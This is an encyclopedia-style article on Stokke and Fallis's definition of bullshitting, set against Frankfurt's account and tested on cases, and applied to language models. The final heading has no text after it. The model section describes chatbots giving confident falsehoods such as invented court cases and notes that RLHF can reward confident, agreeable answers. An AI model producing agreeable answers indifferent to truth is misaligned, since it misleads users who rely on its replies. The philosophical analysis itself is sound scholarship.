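# Stokke and Fallis's definition of bullshitting and whether it fits language models

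## The definition and the idea in Frankfurt that it refines

In philosophy, bullshitting means speaking with indifference to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word this technical sense in *On Bullshit* in 1986, and philosophers have argued since about what a bullshitter is indifferent to. In "Bullshitting, Lying, and Indifference toward Truth", published in the journal *Ergo* in 2017, Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis proposed that a bullshitter offers an answer to a question that the speakers in a conversation are trying to settle, and does not care whether her evidence indicates that the answer is true or false. According to Zubia Landa's *On bullshit and lies* (2025), philosophers have yet to agree on a definition, or on what separates indifference to truth from lying.

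Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent answers to almost any question, and people now use these definitions to ask whether those answers are bullshit. Stokke and Fallis wrote about human speakers, so applying their definition to a machine extends it beyond the cases they discussed. They also defined bullshitting, which is something a speaker does. The philosopher Sarah A. Fisher distinguishes this act from bullshit, the thing produced, and leaves open whether either can occur without the other.

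### Frankfurt's bullshitter

Frankfurt's best-known example is a Fourth of July orator who holds forth about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided Founding Fathers. The orator is not trying to deceive anyone about American history. He wants the audience to take him for a patriot, a man of deep feeling about the nation's origins and of proper humility before God. Whether the Founders really had divine guidance plays no part in his decision to say that they did. (Frankfurt brings him in as a case of "humbug", a notion he borrows from the philosopher Max Black, but later writers treat the orator as the model bullshitter.)

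Frankfurt draws the idea of indifference from an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein's friend Fania Pascal had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Disgusted, he replied that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt reads this as a complaint that Pascal was not trying to get it right, rather than that she had lied or made a mistake. He takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

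Indifference to the truth sets the bullshitter apart from both the honest speaker and the liar, who have to pay attention to the facts. Frankfurt observes that for most people, the falsity of a statement is a reason, however weak, not to make it. For someone who lies purely for the love of lying, it is a reason to make the statement, and for the bullshitter it is not a reason either way. Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still objectionable because of how it was made.

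Frankfurt also requires concealment. The bullshitter "misrepresents what he is up to" by presenting himself as someone trying to convey the truth and hiding that truth is of no central interest to him. Frankfurt therefore excludes bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions on religion or sex without anyone holding them to what they say. They also speak without much concern for the truth, but they don't pretend otherwise.

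In Frankfurt's original essay, lying and bullshitting seem mutually exclusive, but in 2002 he conceded that they can overlap. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, quote the passage, which is about advertisers. Frankfurt presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, so their advertisements are bullshit. Some of them also know unwelcome facts about the product. When they say the opposite, they are lying as well as bullshitting, because they can know that a claim is false without caring that it is.

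The concession is sensible, but it creates a problem for the account. Most people lie to get something else, such as a sale or a quiet evening, and don't care about saying something false for its own sake. If that counts as indifference to truth, nearly every liar is a bullshitter, and Frankfurt's original contrast between lying and bullshitting disappears. In 2017, Stokke and Fallis responded by changing what the bullshitter is indifferent to.

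### Conversation as inquiry

Stokke and Fallis base their definition on an account of what conversation is for, which they draw from two theorists of language, Robert Stalnaker and Craige Roberts. Stalnaker's common ground is the body of information that speakers jointly accept for the purposes of the conversation. Speakers add to it as they talk, and their goal, which is highly idealised, is to keep adding true information until it rules out every possibility except the actual world. Roberts pointed out that nobody can pursue this goal all at once, so people take on smaller questions, sometimes asked aloud and sometimes taken for granted, and direct what they say at those. Each of these is a question under discussion, or QUD. Stokke explains this framework in detail in *Lying and Misleading in Discourse*.

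A visitor at a bus stop asks which bus goes to the hospital. Three lines stop there, the 4, the 9 and the 12, and everyone present accepts that exactly one of them is right. The question divides the open possibilities into three cells, one for each line. "The 9" is a complete answer because, if the others accept it, it removes the cells for the 4 and the 12. "Not the 12" is only a partial answer because it leaves two cells. "One of them does" removes nothing, so it is not an answer, and neither is a statement that would remove all three cells. In Stokke's terms, an answer removes at least one cell and keeps at least one. There are therefore 2³ − 2 = 6 possible answers here, three complete and three merely partial.

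In Stokke's example, the question is which of Mary, Kelly and Jim are working. Any combination is possible, so there are eight cells. "Mary is working" leaves four of them, "Mary and Kelly are working" leaves two, and "Only Jim is working" leaves one.

Accepting an answer narrows the possibilities whether or not the answer is true. Suppose the right bus is the 9 and the people at the stop accept "The 12". They have still gone from three possibilities to one, but it is the wrong one, so their inquiry has moved away from the actual world.

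### The definition, clause by clause

Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, quotes the definition from page 295 of the 2017 article. A speaker bullshits relative to a question under discussion *q* if and only if

- she contributes *p* as an answer to *q*, and
- she is not concerned that *p* be an answer her evidence suggests is true, or one her evidence suggests is false.

The "not" applies to the whole "or" phrase, so a bullshitter lacks both concerns. If lacking just one were enough, the definition would count every honest speaker as a bullshitter, since honest speakers have no interest in giving false answers.

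The definition treats bullshitting as relative to a question, and a single remark can bear on several questions. Suppose a man at the bus stop tells the visitor, "The 9. I take it to work every morning." He is careful to describe his commute accurately because he wants people to know that he has a job, but he has never noticed where the 9 goes after he gets off. He is bullshitting relative to the visitor's question, even though he is sincere relative to the question of how he gets to work.

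The question a remark addresses also helps determine what the remark says. In one of Stokke's examples, Doris insulted her boss, Sean, at a party, stayed friends with him, and later lost her job because of cutbacks. Her resentful ex-husband says, truthfully, that she insulted Sean at a party. Stokke counts this as a lie if it answers "Why did Doris lose her job?", because it then gives a false reason for the dismissal, but as only misleading if it answers a question about how she and Sean get on.

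On Stokke's account, to assert something is to say it and thereby propose it for the common ground. Information can also enter the common ground in other ways, such as by implication, and Whitcomb, in *Bullshit Questions*, reads "contributing an answer" in the 2017 definition as covering those too. For example, a colleague asserts that Billy is a good philosophy student, and after a long pause a second teacher remarks that Billy's writings have had good penmanship. The second teacher may care a good deal that the remark is true. But it also implies that Billy is bad at philosophy, and if the teacher does not care whether that is so, the remark is bullshit by implication.

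Briciu gives a similar case in which the motive is clearer. Ann asks whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea has no idea, but she wants to seem well informed and knows that Smith travels often, so she replies that he has been visiting New York a lot. Her reply is true, but it suggests that he has a girlfriend there, which is a guess she has no interest in checking.

A speaker can also bullshit through presupposition, meaning what a remark takes for granted. Whitcomb imagines two people bantering about whether the queen stole the tarts, when one of them asks, "How come the tarts aren't stolen after all?" The question asserts nothing, but it presupposes that nobody stole the tarts, and the person asking is only there for the fun. Whitcomb grants that the question under discussion may have changed by then, but this makes no difference, because the speaker does not care about the true answer, whichever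 question it is.

Whitcomb also counts as bullshit the question of a jaded attorney who asks each new client whether they are innocent but long ago stopped caring whether the reply is true. The definition as Briciu quotes it does not cover this question, because the attorney puts forward no answer, even by implication.

"Contributes" also has to describe what the speaker does publicly, not her motive. In a 2025 restatement of their view, Stokke and Fallis discuss a patriotic orator who, in their version, disbelieves her own story. They say she is not interested in answering questions under discussion at all. If contributing an answer required wanting to settle the question, she would not satisfy the opening clause, and the definition would exclude the speaker it most needs to include. She has to count as contributing an answer just because she says something that, if the audience accepts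 it, rules out possibilities.

The definition refers to the speaker's evidence, which an earlier formula of Fallis's from 2014, also quoted by Briciu, did not mention. The earlier formula called an assertion bullshit if the speaker did not care whether the inquiry got closer to the truth, got further away or stayed where it was. The later wording is more exacting. People have access to the truth only through some sort of evidence, so if they ignore the evidence, their concern for truth cannot affect what they say. Someone who blurts out "The 9" and then hopes to be right cares about the truth, but did not use that concern to choose the answer.

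A speaker who wants to give a wrong answer must first work out which answers are wrong, and for that she uses the same evidence as an honest speaker. Frankfurt describes the two as playing on opposite sides in the same game. Stokke and Fallis's definition keeps that idea but applies it to a particular inquiry. Anyone who tries to steer the inquiry towards the truth or away from it is taking part in the game, while a bullshitter tries to do neither.

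### Four people at the bus stop

Suppose again that the 9 is the right bus, and that the visitor puts the question to four people in turn.

Ana read the timetable this morning and says "The 9" because that is what it showed. She cares whether her evidence supports her answer, so she is not bullshitting.

Ben says "The 4", but his timetable is out of date, and the route changed last month. He chose the answer because his evidence pointed to it. Since the definition concerns the speaker's own evidence, Ben is mistaken but not bullshitting. Briciu instead defines bullshitting as carelessness towards the evidence, and he lets the subject and the standards of the conversation, rather than the speaker, determine how much evidence is adequate. If a person giving directions to a hospital ought to have checked the date on the timetable, Ben is bullshitting by Briciu's standard even though he is trying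 his best to be right. Briciu considers it a shortcoming of the 2017 definition that it doesn't count some honest speakers as bullshitters, and notes that Stokke and Fallis acknowledged this.

Carla has read the current timetable and wants the visitor to get lost. She says "The 12", but any other wrong answer, such as "The 4", would have suited her equally well. She is lying, not bullshitting, because she is concerned to give an answer that her evidence suggests is false. It is harder to classify a liar who wants one particular answer accepted and for whom its falsity is incidental. Stokke and Fallis held in 2017 that such a liar still cares how the question is answered.

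A visitor asks Dev how to get to the hospital. Dev has never looked at a timetable, but he wants to pass for a local, so he says "The 9" because it is the first number that comes to mind. He is bullshitting, even though his answer happens to be right and the visitor arrives on time.

If the bus company swapped the routes tomorrow and posted a new timetable, Ana and Carla would change their answers after reading it, and so would Ben if somebody handed him a copy. Dev would still say "The 9". This test is not part of the definition. Whether a person's answer would change is only a symptom of what the definition describes, but it is useful because an observer can look for it without knowing what anybody cares about.

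### What changes from Frankfurt

Stokke and Fallis's largest change to Frankfurt's account is that their bullshitter does not care how her contribution bears on the question, whereas Frankfurt's does not care whether his statements are true. Usually a speaker who is indifferent to one is indifferent to the other, but Bea can be careful that everything she says about New York is true and still bullshit about the girlfriend. Briciu thinks that Frankfurt's account could stretch to cover her if "speaking" includes whatever a speaker conveys, but Frankfurt himself did not draw the distinction.

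Some careful bullshit may escape both Frankfurt's account and Stokke and Fallis's. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) argues that the most prominent theories cannot handle "truth-tracking" bullshit, such as graphs that are literally true but present their data deceptively. Stokke and Fallis can accommodate such cases more easily than Frankfurt can, because their definition concerns indifference to the question being answered rather than to the truth of the sentence. But someone who carefully makes a misleading graph is hardly indifferent to the answer people will draw from it.

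The definition also drops the requirement that the speaker hide her lack of concern, so a person can bullshit in front of an audience that knows what is going on. Whitcomb accepts such "baldfaced" cases, following the philosophers Tim Kenyon and Jennifer Saul, and even finds one in a bull session, which Frankfurt had distinguished from bullshitting by its lack of pretence. This matters for machines because an intention to hide something is a lot to attribute to a program. The later distinction between hard and soft bullshit depends on whether that intention is present.

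### Why the question arises for language models

Language models raise the question of bullshitting because of how developers train them. A model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In the first phase, developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers to raise the probability of whatever word actually followed. The penalty at each step is −log P(next word | text so far). That formula has no term for truth, so a widely repeated error can carry as low a penalty as a widely repeated fact, although getting facts right often helps the prediction. The next phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high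 predicted ratings. Raters often prefer correct answers, but they can also like confident and agreeable ones, and they cannot check everything. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems or code that has to pass tests, where the reward does depend on being right. A model that tells the visitor "The 9" is therefore the product of several pressures, only some of which have to do with truth, and the 2017 definition does not specify which of them, if any, could amount to a concern with what the evidence suggests.

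## Testing the definition on example speakers

Philosophers usually test a definition of bullshitting by describing a speaker, judging whether she is bullshitting, and checking whether the definition gives the same result. The evidence is therefore people's judgements, which differ. Briciu points out that "bullshit" is a term of abuse that people use loosely, and that it has more than one meaning. The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists both rubbish and trivial or insincere talk. A case counts strongly against a definition if nearly everyone judges it the opposite way. If judgements split, the case mostly shows what the definition implies, and its defenders need other grounds for preferring it, such as how much it explains.

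Briciu claims only that his account covers a great many cases. In *Bullshit activities*, Easwaran (2023) aims for a useful concept and does not promise that it will match ordinary usage. In *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, Florian Cova says he is not studying how people use the word, but all three still argue from cases.

### Speakers who are careful with the truth

Thomas Carson describes a politician who opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support abortion rights. Someone asks whether she would nominate Supreme Court candidates who support *Roe v. Wade*, which had established a constitutional right to abortion. She replies that many things matter in a nomination, the Court is a venerable institution, and she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. As Cova explains, she cares about saying something true because she doesn't want to be caught in a falsehood on television.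 Frankfurt's account therefore excludes her, although she seems to be bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis's definition can include her because she has no interest in answering the question. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stokke discusses other such speakers in *Lying and Insincerity*.

The politician doesn't perfectly fit the wording of the definition, because most of her speech doesn't answer the question of whom she would nominate: it rules out no one. The definition includes her only if "contributes *p* as an answer" also covers remarks that are merely presented as answers.

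In another of Carson's examples, an administrator at a university hostile to atheists asks a teacher there whether a colleague is an atheist. The colleague is one, and is also the teacher's friend. The truth would harm him, but the teacher is afraid of being caught if he flatly denies that his friend is an atheist. He says instead that the colleague always went to church as a boy and loved singing Christmas carols, which he knows is false. Carson calls this bullshit. Briciu thinks it also counts as bullshit under Stokke and Fallis's definition, but he disagrees with that classification. He thinks the teacher is lying about the colleague's childhood and misleading the administrator about the colleague's present beliefs.

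The teacher is weaker evidence against Frankfurt than the politician. He picks his story for its effect, as Frankfurt's advertisers do, so Frankfurt's 2002 concession could cover him. It is also unclear whether he is bullshitting under the 2017 definition. If he only wants the conversation to end, he is indifferent to how the administrator's question is answered. If he wants the administrator to conclude that his friend is not an atheist, he is promoting an answer he knows is false, which Stokke and Fallis treat as lying or misleading rather than bullshitting.

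In an example from Stokke that Briciu quotes, Lisa is planning a fishing trip to Lake Mountain View with two friends, and one of them says she hopes the fishing is good there. Lisa has no idea whether it is, but in her excitement she says it is outstanding. Stokke judges that she is bullshitting, and Briciu agrees. Lisa probably cares whether she is right, since she plans to fish there. But she meets the 2017 definition because she ignores her lack of evidence.

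### Four liars

Carla, who misdirected the visitor at the bus stop, was easy to classify because any wrong answer suited her. Most liars aren't like that. In one of Stokke and Fallis's examples, a friend invites Jerry to dinner. Jerry has no plans but would rather stay at home and watch television, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. They call this an ordinary lie. Jerry wants his friend to believe one particular thing, which happens to be false, so that he can stay at home.

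The other three liars are as follows.

- Some children tell a stranger that the library is "two blocks that way", knowing that it isn't, just for the hell of it. Augustine called a lie told purely for the pleasure of lying a "real lie". Stokke and Fallis would probably extend the term to anyone whose plan requires a falsehood, for instance someone who wants a rival to believe something false so that he can discredit him. Carla would then be a real liar too.
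- A Fourth of July orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree. She has researched his life and firmly believes that the story is false, but she wants to look patriotic and doesn't mind whether anybody believes her.
- Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella. He is going to Chicago, and she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite.

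Philosophers largely agree that the children are not bullshitting and that the orator is both bullshitting and lying. Jerry and Louise are harder to classify. They don't want to say something false for its own sake, but they aren't trying to tell the truth either. On the most obvious reading of the 2017 definition, they lack both of the concerns it mentions, so they are bullshitting. Fallis had accepted this result for ordinary liars in an earlier paper, "Frankfurt Wasn't Bullshitting!". In 2017 he and Stokke avoided it by distinguishing two readings of a sentence.

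The sentence "Louise wants to answer with something she believes false" is ambiguous in the same way as "Maria wants to marry a dentist", which can mean that Maria is looking for a dentist, or that she wants to marry Paul, who happens to be a dentist. On the general reading, the speaker wants the answer to be false, which is true of the children but not of Louise. On the specific reading, the speaker wants to give a particular answer that she believes is false. This is true of Louise, who wants to say that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year.

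Stokke and Fallis argued in 2017 that the specific reading is enough to show that Louise is not bullshitting. She starts a small inquiry into the weather in Chicago and wants it to end with her and her listener both accepting that it always rains there. The orator doesn't satisfy even the specific reading, because she isn't trying to settle any question about Washington. She would tell any story that made her look like a patriot. Most lies are therefore not bullshit on this account, but some are, so Cova is mistaken when he writes that it never counts a lie as bullshit.

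On the specific reading, however, Louise needs very little to avoid bullshitting. She has to want her hearers to accept a particular answer and to believe that it is false, but her belief need not influence what she says. A saleswoman who thought the claim was true, and made it only to sell umbrellas, would not be bullshitting either. On this reading, bullshitters are mainly people who don't care which answer their hearers accept and people, like Dev at the bus stop, who have no opinion about whether their answer is right.

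Easwaran divides speakers along almost the same line, but he treats lying and bullshitting as mutually exclusive. An honest speaker believes what she says, and her primary intention involves getting the hearer to believe it by trusting her honesty. A liar has the same intention but believes what she says is false. Everyone else is bullshitting, either because their primary intention does not involve being believed in this way or because they have no belief about whether the statement is true. Jerry, Louise and the children therefore count only as liars, and the orator only as a bullshitter.

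The last result is awkward because she asserts something she firmly believes is false. Easwaran accepts a similar result for the film *Spartacus*, in which captured rebels each declare "I am Spartacus!" to stop a Roman general from identifying the real Spartacus. He classifies their statements as bullshit, but grants that anyone who wants to call them lies might prefer an account like Stokke and Fallis's, on which a statement can be both. An advantage of his account is that it extends easily to other speech acts, and even to activities that involve no speech.

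### The 2025 test

In November 2025, Stokke and Fallis returned to Louise. Some people feel that she is bullshitting as well as lying, while Jerry is only lying. One explanation is that a moral difference is distorting their judgement, because Louise is after money and Jerry wants to spare his friend's feelings. Stokke and Fallis explore the possibility that the two also differ in how they speak. Their idea is that a bullshitter fails to be guided by the truth. A speaker is not guided by the truth in saying *p* if both of these hold:

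- if she believed that *p* was true, she would say *p* for reasons *R*, and
- if she believed that *p* was false, she would say *p* for the same reasons *R*.

The orator meets both conditions. She would tell the cherry-tree story to look patriotic, whether or not she believed it. Louise seems to meet them too, since she would try to sell the umbrella by saying that it always rains in Chicago, whatever she believed about the weather. Jerry is different, at least in the version of his story that Stokke and Fallis consider most plausible. He is using dinner with his mother as an excuse, but if he were having dinner with her, he would say so because it was true.

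Stokke and Fallis add that this is too simple, since people rarely say something only because it is true. People also want to persuade, comfort or advise. The test therefore requires only that a speaker's reasons differ depending on whether she believes what she says. Stokke and Fallis note that this still needs refining, because people often have several reasons for a remark, and a speaker shouldn't fail the test just because one of her reasons would apply whether or not she believed it.

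Stokke and Fallis then ask why Louise should be any different from Jerry. If she believed that it always rained in Chicago, perhaps she would say so because it was true and merely be pleased that it helped her sell an umbrella. They answer that she still wouldn't be trying to inform Tom about the weather. He could fairly complain that she was only saying it to make a sale, even if she happened to believe it. The same complaint sounds wrong when made to Jerry if he really does have plans with his mother. Someone could tell him that he would have lied if he had been free, but that accuses him of being untrustworthy, not of bullshitting.

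This answer depends heavily on details the stories leave open. In a note, Stokke and Fallis concede that if Jerry's overriding aim is to avoid the dinner, he is arguably bullshitting after all. Their own story is uncomfortably close to this, since he lies because he would rather watch television. Louise might be a scrupulous person having a bad day, who would normally mention the weather only to help her customers. Applying the test requires knowing why a person would have spoken in a situation that never arose.

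An observer cannot find this out just by checking whether the person's words would change, because the difference lies entirely in the person's reasons for saying them. Jerry, for example, would say "I'm having dinner with my mother" whether or not it was true.

The two conditions also fit Dev badly. He has no opinion about the 9, but he wants to pass for a local, so if he came to believe it was the wrong bus, he would probably name another. The second condition would then be false. Stokke and Fallis also put the idea more loosely, comparing situations in which the speaker believes *p* with situations in which she doesn't. This version fits him better, because he would say "The 9" to seem local whether he had no opinion or thought it was right.

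Stokke and Fallis ask whether the argument can be sustained and make their conclusion conditional on it being "on the right track". If it is, only the verdict on Louise changes from 2017. The table shows which of the four liars are bullshitting under each account.

| Speaker | Fallis's earlier paper | Stokke and Fallis, 2017 | Easwaran | Stokke and Fallis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry | yes | no | no | no |
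| Louise | yes | no | no | yes |
| The children | no | no | no | no |
| The orator | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Honest people who spread falsehoods

A mother decides not to vaccinate her child after doing her own research on the internet, and she tells anyone who asks that vaccines cause autism. Briciu thinks she is bullshitting, even though she is sincere and believes the evidence supports her. He says the same of a character invented by the philosopher Michael Wreen, a man who tours the United States lecturing on a system for beating casinos. The man has worked on the system for years and believes it is flawless, but it is full of silly mistakes.

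Both are honest speakers of the kind that Stokke and Fallis knowingly left out, and Briciu's standard of carelessness includes them. A person can be careless without having an attitude of indifference, because carelessness is a failure to take the care that one ought to take. Someone can care a great deal about not infecting other people and still forget to take precautions. Briciu connects carelessness to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. The linguist Marta Dynel lets the speaker decide what counts as adequate. Briciu objects that hearers expect speakers to be reliable as well as sincere, and that a speaker can be unreliable without realising it.

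Stokke and Fallis could reply that the mother is repeating bullshit without bullshitting, since their definition concerns the act and not the thing produced. Briciu says they would also have to explain why ordinary people mistakenly call her a bullshitter. Easwaran's explanation is that people often call a statement bullshit because they reasonably assume it was produced in the way Frankfurt described, even when the speaker didn't produce it that way. The casino lecturer invented his system, so he cannot be repeating somebody else's bullshit, but Easwaran thinks "nonsense" is a good enough word for claims that are simply worthless.

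Briciu's alternative also faces a problem, which Cova raises against similar accounts. John generally trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. If he repeats a claim that homeopathy can cure cancer, he seems to be spouting bullshit. If he repeats a claim that homeopathy doesn't work, he doesn't seem to be, although he has been just as careful or careless. An account based on how the speaker handles evidence has to treat the two cases alike. If John is careless in both, then on such an account much everyday conversation is bullshit. Briciu is willing to accept something close to this, and suggests that all of us are careless with evidence from time to time.

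### Truthful menus and CVs

Cova's own examples pose a different problem, because their writers don't seem to be bullshitting on the 2017 definition. A restaurant lists fish and potatoes as "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". A student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet writes on her CV that she was responsible for data management, integration and integrity at a professor's laboratory. Cova considers both descriptions obvious bullshit, but the writers took care that they were true, and they answer the questions a diner or an employer would ask.

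Cova instead defines bullshit as a claim that seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry but turns out to make a much less interesting one when a minimally competent person looks into it. This definition does not depend on the state of mind of whoever made the claim, so it can also cover text that a program generated. He defines bullshitting separately, as communicating with more concern for the overall impression than for any particular claim, while knowing that one has no good reason to think the impression is warranted.

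Stokke and Fallis don't discuss menus or CVs in their 2025 article, but their definition allows a partial reply because it makes bullshitting relative to a question. The student answers "What did you do at the laboratory?" with care, but her CV also suggests an answer to "How good are you at managing data?" If she has never considered whether that second answer is true, she is bullshitting relative to the second question. If she knows she is hopeless at managing data and wants the employer to think otherwise, she resembles Louise, and on the 2017 account she is misleading the employer rather than bullshitting. This reply doesn't help with the menu. Cova argues that the menu's grand language conveys only a general impression, with no definite claim for the writer to be indifferent to. The only good answer seems to be that the menu is bullshit but its writer isn't bullshitting.

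Cova also thinks the definition wrongly includes some people, such as a philosophy student who has heard that other specialists reject her teacher's interpretation of a great philosopher. She doesn't care who is right, and in her exam she writes what the teacher wants to read. Stokke and Fallis could reply that the question in an exam is what the student has learned, and that she answers this question carefully. Cova anticipates a stronger reply, that an exam isn't an inquiry at all, and objects that it would stop them from counting another of Carson's example students, who does bullshit in an exam. The first reply avoids that objection, because a student can still bullshit about what she has learned.

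His other example is Bob, who has a medical condition that gives him very good days and very bad ones. Bob is so tired of people asking how he is that he always says "fine" without thinking. When "How are you?" is only a greeting, there may be no real question under discussion. But Bob's friends are worried and want to know, so the definition implies that he is bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis could accept that, since it isn't obviously wrong to call his answer bullshitting.

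### The creationist teacher

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of Stella is a problem for the part of the definition that helped with Lisa. Stella is a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. She believes on faith that God created the species, and readily admits that the scientific evidence against this is overwhelming. Stokke imagines someone asking her in a private conversation what she thinks about the origin of species, and her replying, "God created the species." According to Briciu, Stokke says that Stella is surely not bullshitting, and uses the case against accounts based on Grice's rule about evidence.

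But the 2017 definition seems to imply that Stella is bullshitting. She isn't concerned to give an answer that her evidence supports, because she thinks her evidence points the other way. She also isn't trying to give an answer that her evidence suggests is false, since she believes what she says. Stokke and Fallis could use the specific reading they used for Louise, because Stella wants to give as her answer a particular claim that her evidence suggests is false. She would then not count as bullshitting, but the definition would group her with people who are trying to lead an inquiry astray.

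Briciu thinks the verdict depends on the setting. If Stella gave the same answer in a theoretical biology seminar, or while testifying in court about what schools should teach, most people would probably call it bullshit. He suggests that when she gives it in private, people may hear her as affirming her faith rather than claiming to know how species arose.

Stokke and Fallis can put this more simply in terms of questions under discussion. In the private conversation, the question is what Stella thinks, and she has excellent evidence about that. In the seminar, the question is where species came from, and the definition counts her as a bullshitter. This reply works less well if her friend wants to know where species came from and is asking Stella because she is a teacher.

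The 2025 test gives a different result because it depends on the speaker's beliefs, not her evidence. If Stella stopped believing that God created the species, she would stop saying it, so she doesn't meet the second condition even in the seminar. Lisa probably doesn't meet it either, since she would be unlikely to call the fishing outstanding if she believed it was bad. A test based on belief therefore doesn't classify Stella as bullshitting, but it no longer explains why Lisa is.

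## The arguments over whether language models bullshit

Stella, Louise and the other example speakers all have beliefs and reasons for speaking. Fisher observes that the rival definitions of bullshitting assume this, including the one based on indifference toward inquiry, which she credits to Stokke and Fallis. Nobody needed to ask whether something without a mind could bullshit until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of that year, Ethan Mollick had called it a "consummate bullshitter" that would readily explain how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation.

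The academic debate began in earnest with "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They use Frankfurt's account of bullshit and do not cite Stokke and Fallis.

### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater start from a tension in Frankfurt. He mostly describes bullshit by what is missing, a concern with truth, but he also says that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Some of his own examples don't fit that addition. Fania Pascal was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about injured dogs, and the people behind the Marlboro advertisements were not pretending to believe that smokers are as brave as cowboys. Hicks and his co-authors therefore define a broad category and divide it in two:

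- Bullshit in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth.
- Hard bullshit is bullshit produced with the intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- Soft bullshit is bullshit produced without that intention.

They then argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it trivially has no intention to convey truths, which they count as indifference. If it does have intentions, its design is the best guide to them, and its makers designed it to continue a text in a likely way, so its aim would be to sound convincing. Because true sentences are often likely ones, ChatGPT will be right more often than chance. Many human bullshitters are too, because a little truth makes the rest of what they say easier to believe.

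The part of this argument about a program with no intentions needs only a definition of indifference, and it would apply to any mindless program, however accurate. The part about design depends on how developers train models, so it could be true of one model but not of its successor.

Hicks and his co-authors recognize that the first half could also make a rock a bullshitter, because a rock doesn't care about truth either. They reply that a rock produces no text, whereas ChatGPT produces meaningful sentences and appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. They also compare ChatGPT with a thesaurus. A student who uses a thesaurus to fill an essay with fancy words and seem sophisticated has written bullshit, but nobody would call the thesaurus a bullshit artist. ChatGPT contributes more, because a student who asks it for a whole essay doesn't choose the sentences.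 They call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" and regard the student who hands in the essay as a bullshitter too.

Hicks and his co-authors are less confident that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention to mislead. They give two arguments that it might. The first is that developers shaped ChatGPT by a process resembling artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind explain the intentions of people and animals in terms of functions that selection produced. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, the matching intention would be to pass for an ordinary conversational partner. The second argument uses Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Hicks and his co-authors think that attributing a desire for truth to ChatGPT leads to bad predictions, and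 that its mistakes are easier to anticipate if people attribute a bullshitter's aims to it instead.

Neither argument is very secure. A chatbot that tells its users it is a program is not passing itself off as a person, although it may still give a false impression of caring about the truth. The argument from prediction depends on how well models performed at the time. The examples given include a lawyer's brief full of invented court cases and a list of five scientific references, none of which existed. If a later model solves nearly every mathematics problem in an exam, the best way to predict its answers is to work out the right ones. Under the intentional stance, that is a reason to attribute a concern for truth to the model, at least in mathematics.

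Hicks and his co-authors want "bullshit" to replace "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods. They argue that hallucinating is a perceptual experience, and models don't perceive. The word also suggests that a normally sound process has failed, but a model produces true and false sentences in the same way. They also worry about the remedies the word suggests. If models were misperceiving their sources, connecting them to real ones should help, but Hicks and his co-authors report that databases and search engines had so far made only a modest difference. They reject "confabulation", which the journalist Benj Edwards prefers, partly because it too implies an occasional lapse.

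A language model's accurate and inaccurate outputs come from a single process. That is a fair objection to the word "hallucination", but it doesn't show that "bullshit" is the right word. People's accurate and inaccurate memories also come from the same faculty, and someone who misremembers a date is not bullshitting.

### Whether a mindless machine can say anything

Fisher thinks that Hicks and his co-authors are broadly right to connect language models with human bullshitters, but she doubts that Frankfurt's account applies so directly. Indifference might be an attitude, in which case a thing with no attitudes cannot have it. She sets that worry aside and argues instead that the general definition refers to a speaker, and that saying something normally requires intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither the wind nor the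 stones have said anything. If a model has no intentions, it isn't a speaker, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher adds in a note that a similar argument works against the competing accounts of bullshitting, which would include Stokke and Fallis's.

The reply about the rock doesn't fully answer Fisher, because it shows only that ChatGPT looks like a speaker, which she accepts. In a footnote, Hicks and his co-authors suggest that people can talk as if a chatbot's sentences express propositions even if, strictly, they don't. But if it is a useful fiction that a chatbot says things, it may also be a useful fiction that it bullshits.

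Fisher's solution is to define "mindless bullshitting" separately for machines, as issuing a claim in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether the claim is true. A model that only predicts one word after another meets this definition, but a chatbot doesn't if it checks a draft against outside sources, passes a calculation to mathematical software, or retrieves the answer from a document. This holds even if the check fails or the sources are poor, because Fisher doesn't think that people who trust bad evidence are bullshitting either.

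In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced five paragraphs about Major falling in at a garden party in the summer of 1992. In November, the same prompt produced a statement that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher thought ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers. Further training could also have changed the response without adding a checking step, but her argument does not depend on which explanation is right.

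Fisher's definition may also demand too much. Most people asked for the capital of France say "Paris" at once, without assessing anything. They aren't bullshitting, because what they learned earlier constrains what they say. Training might sometimes constrain a model in a similar way, in which case the lack of a separate check would be weak evidence that the model is bullshitting. Fisher leaves open whether her definition should extend to people.

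### Judging the output alone

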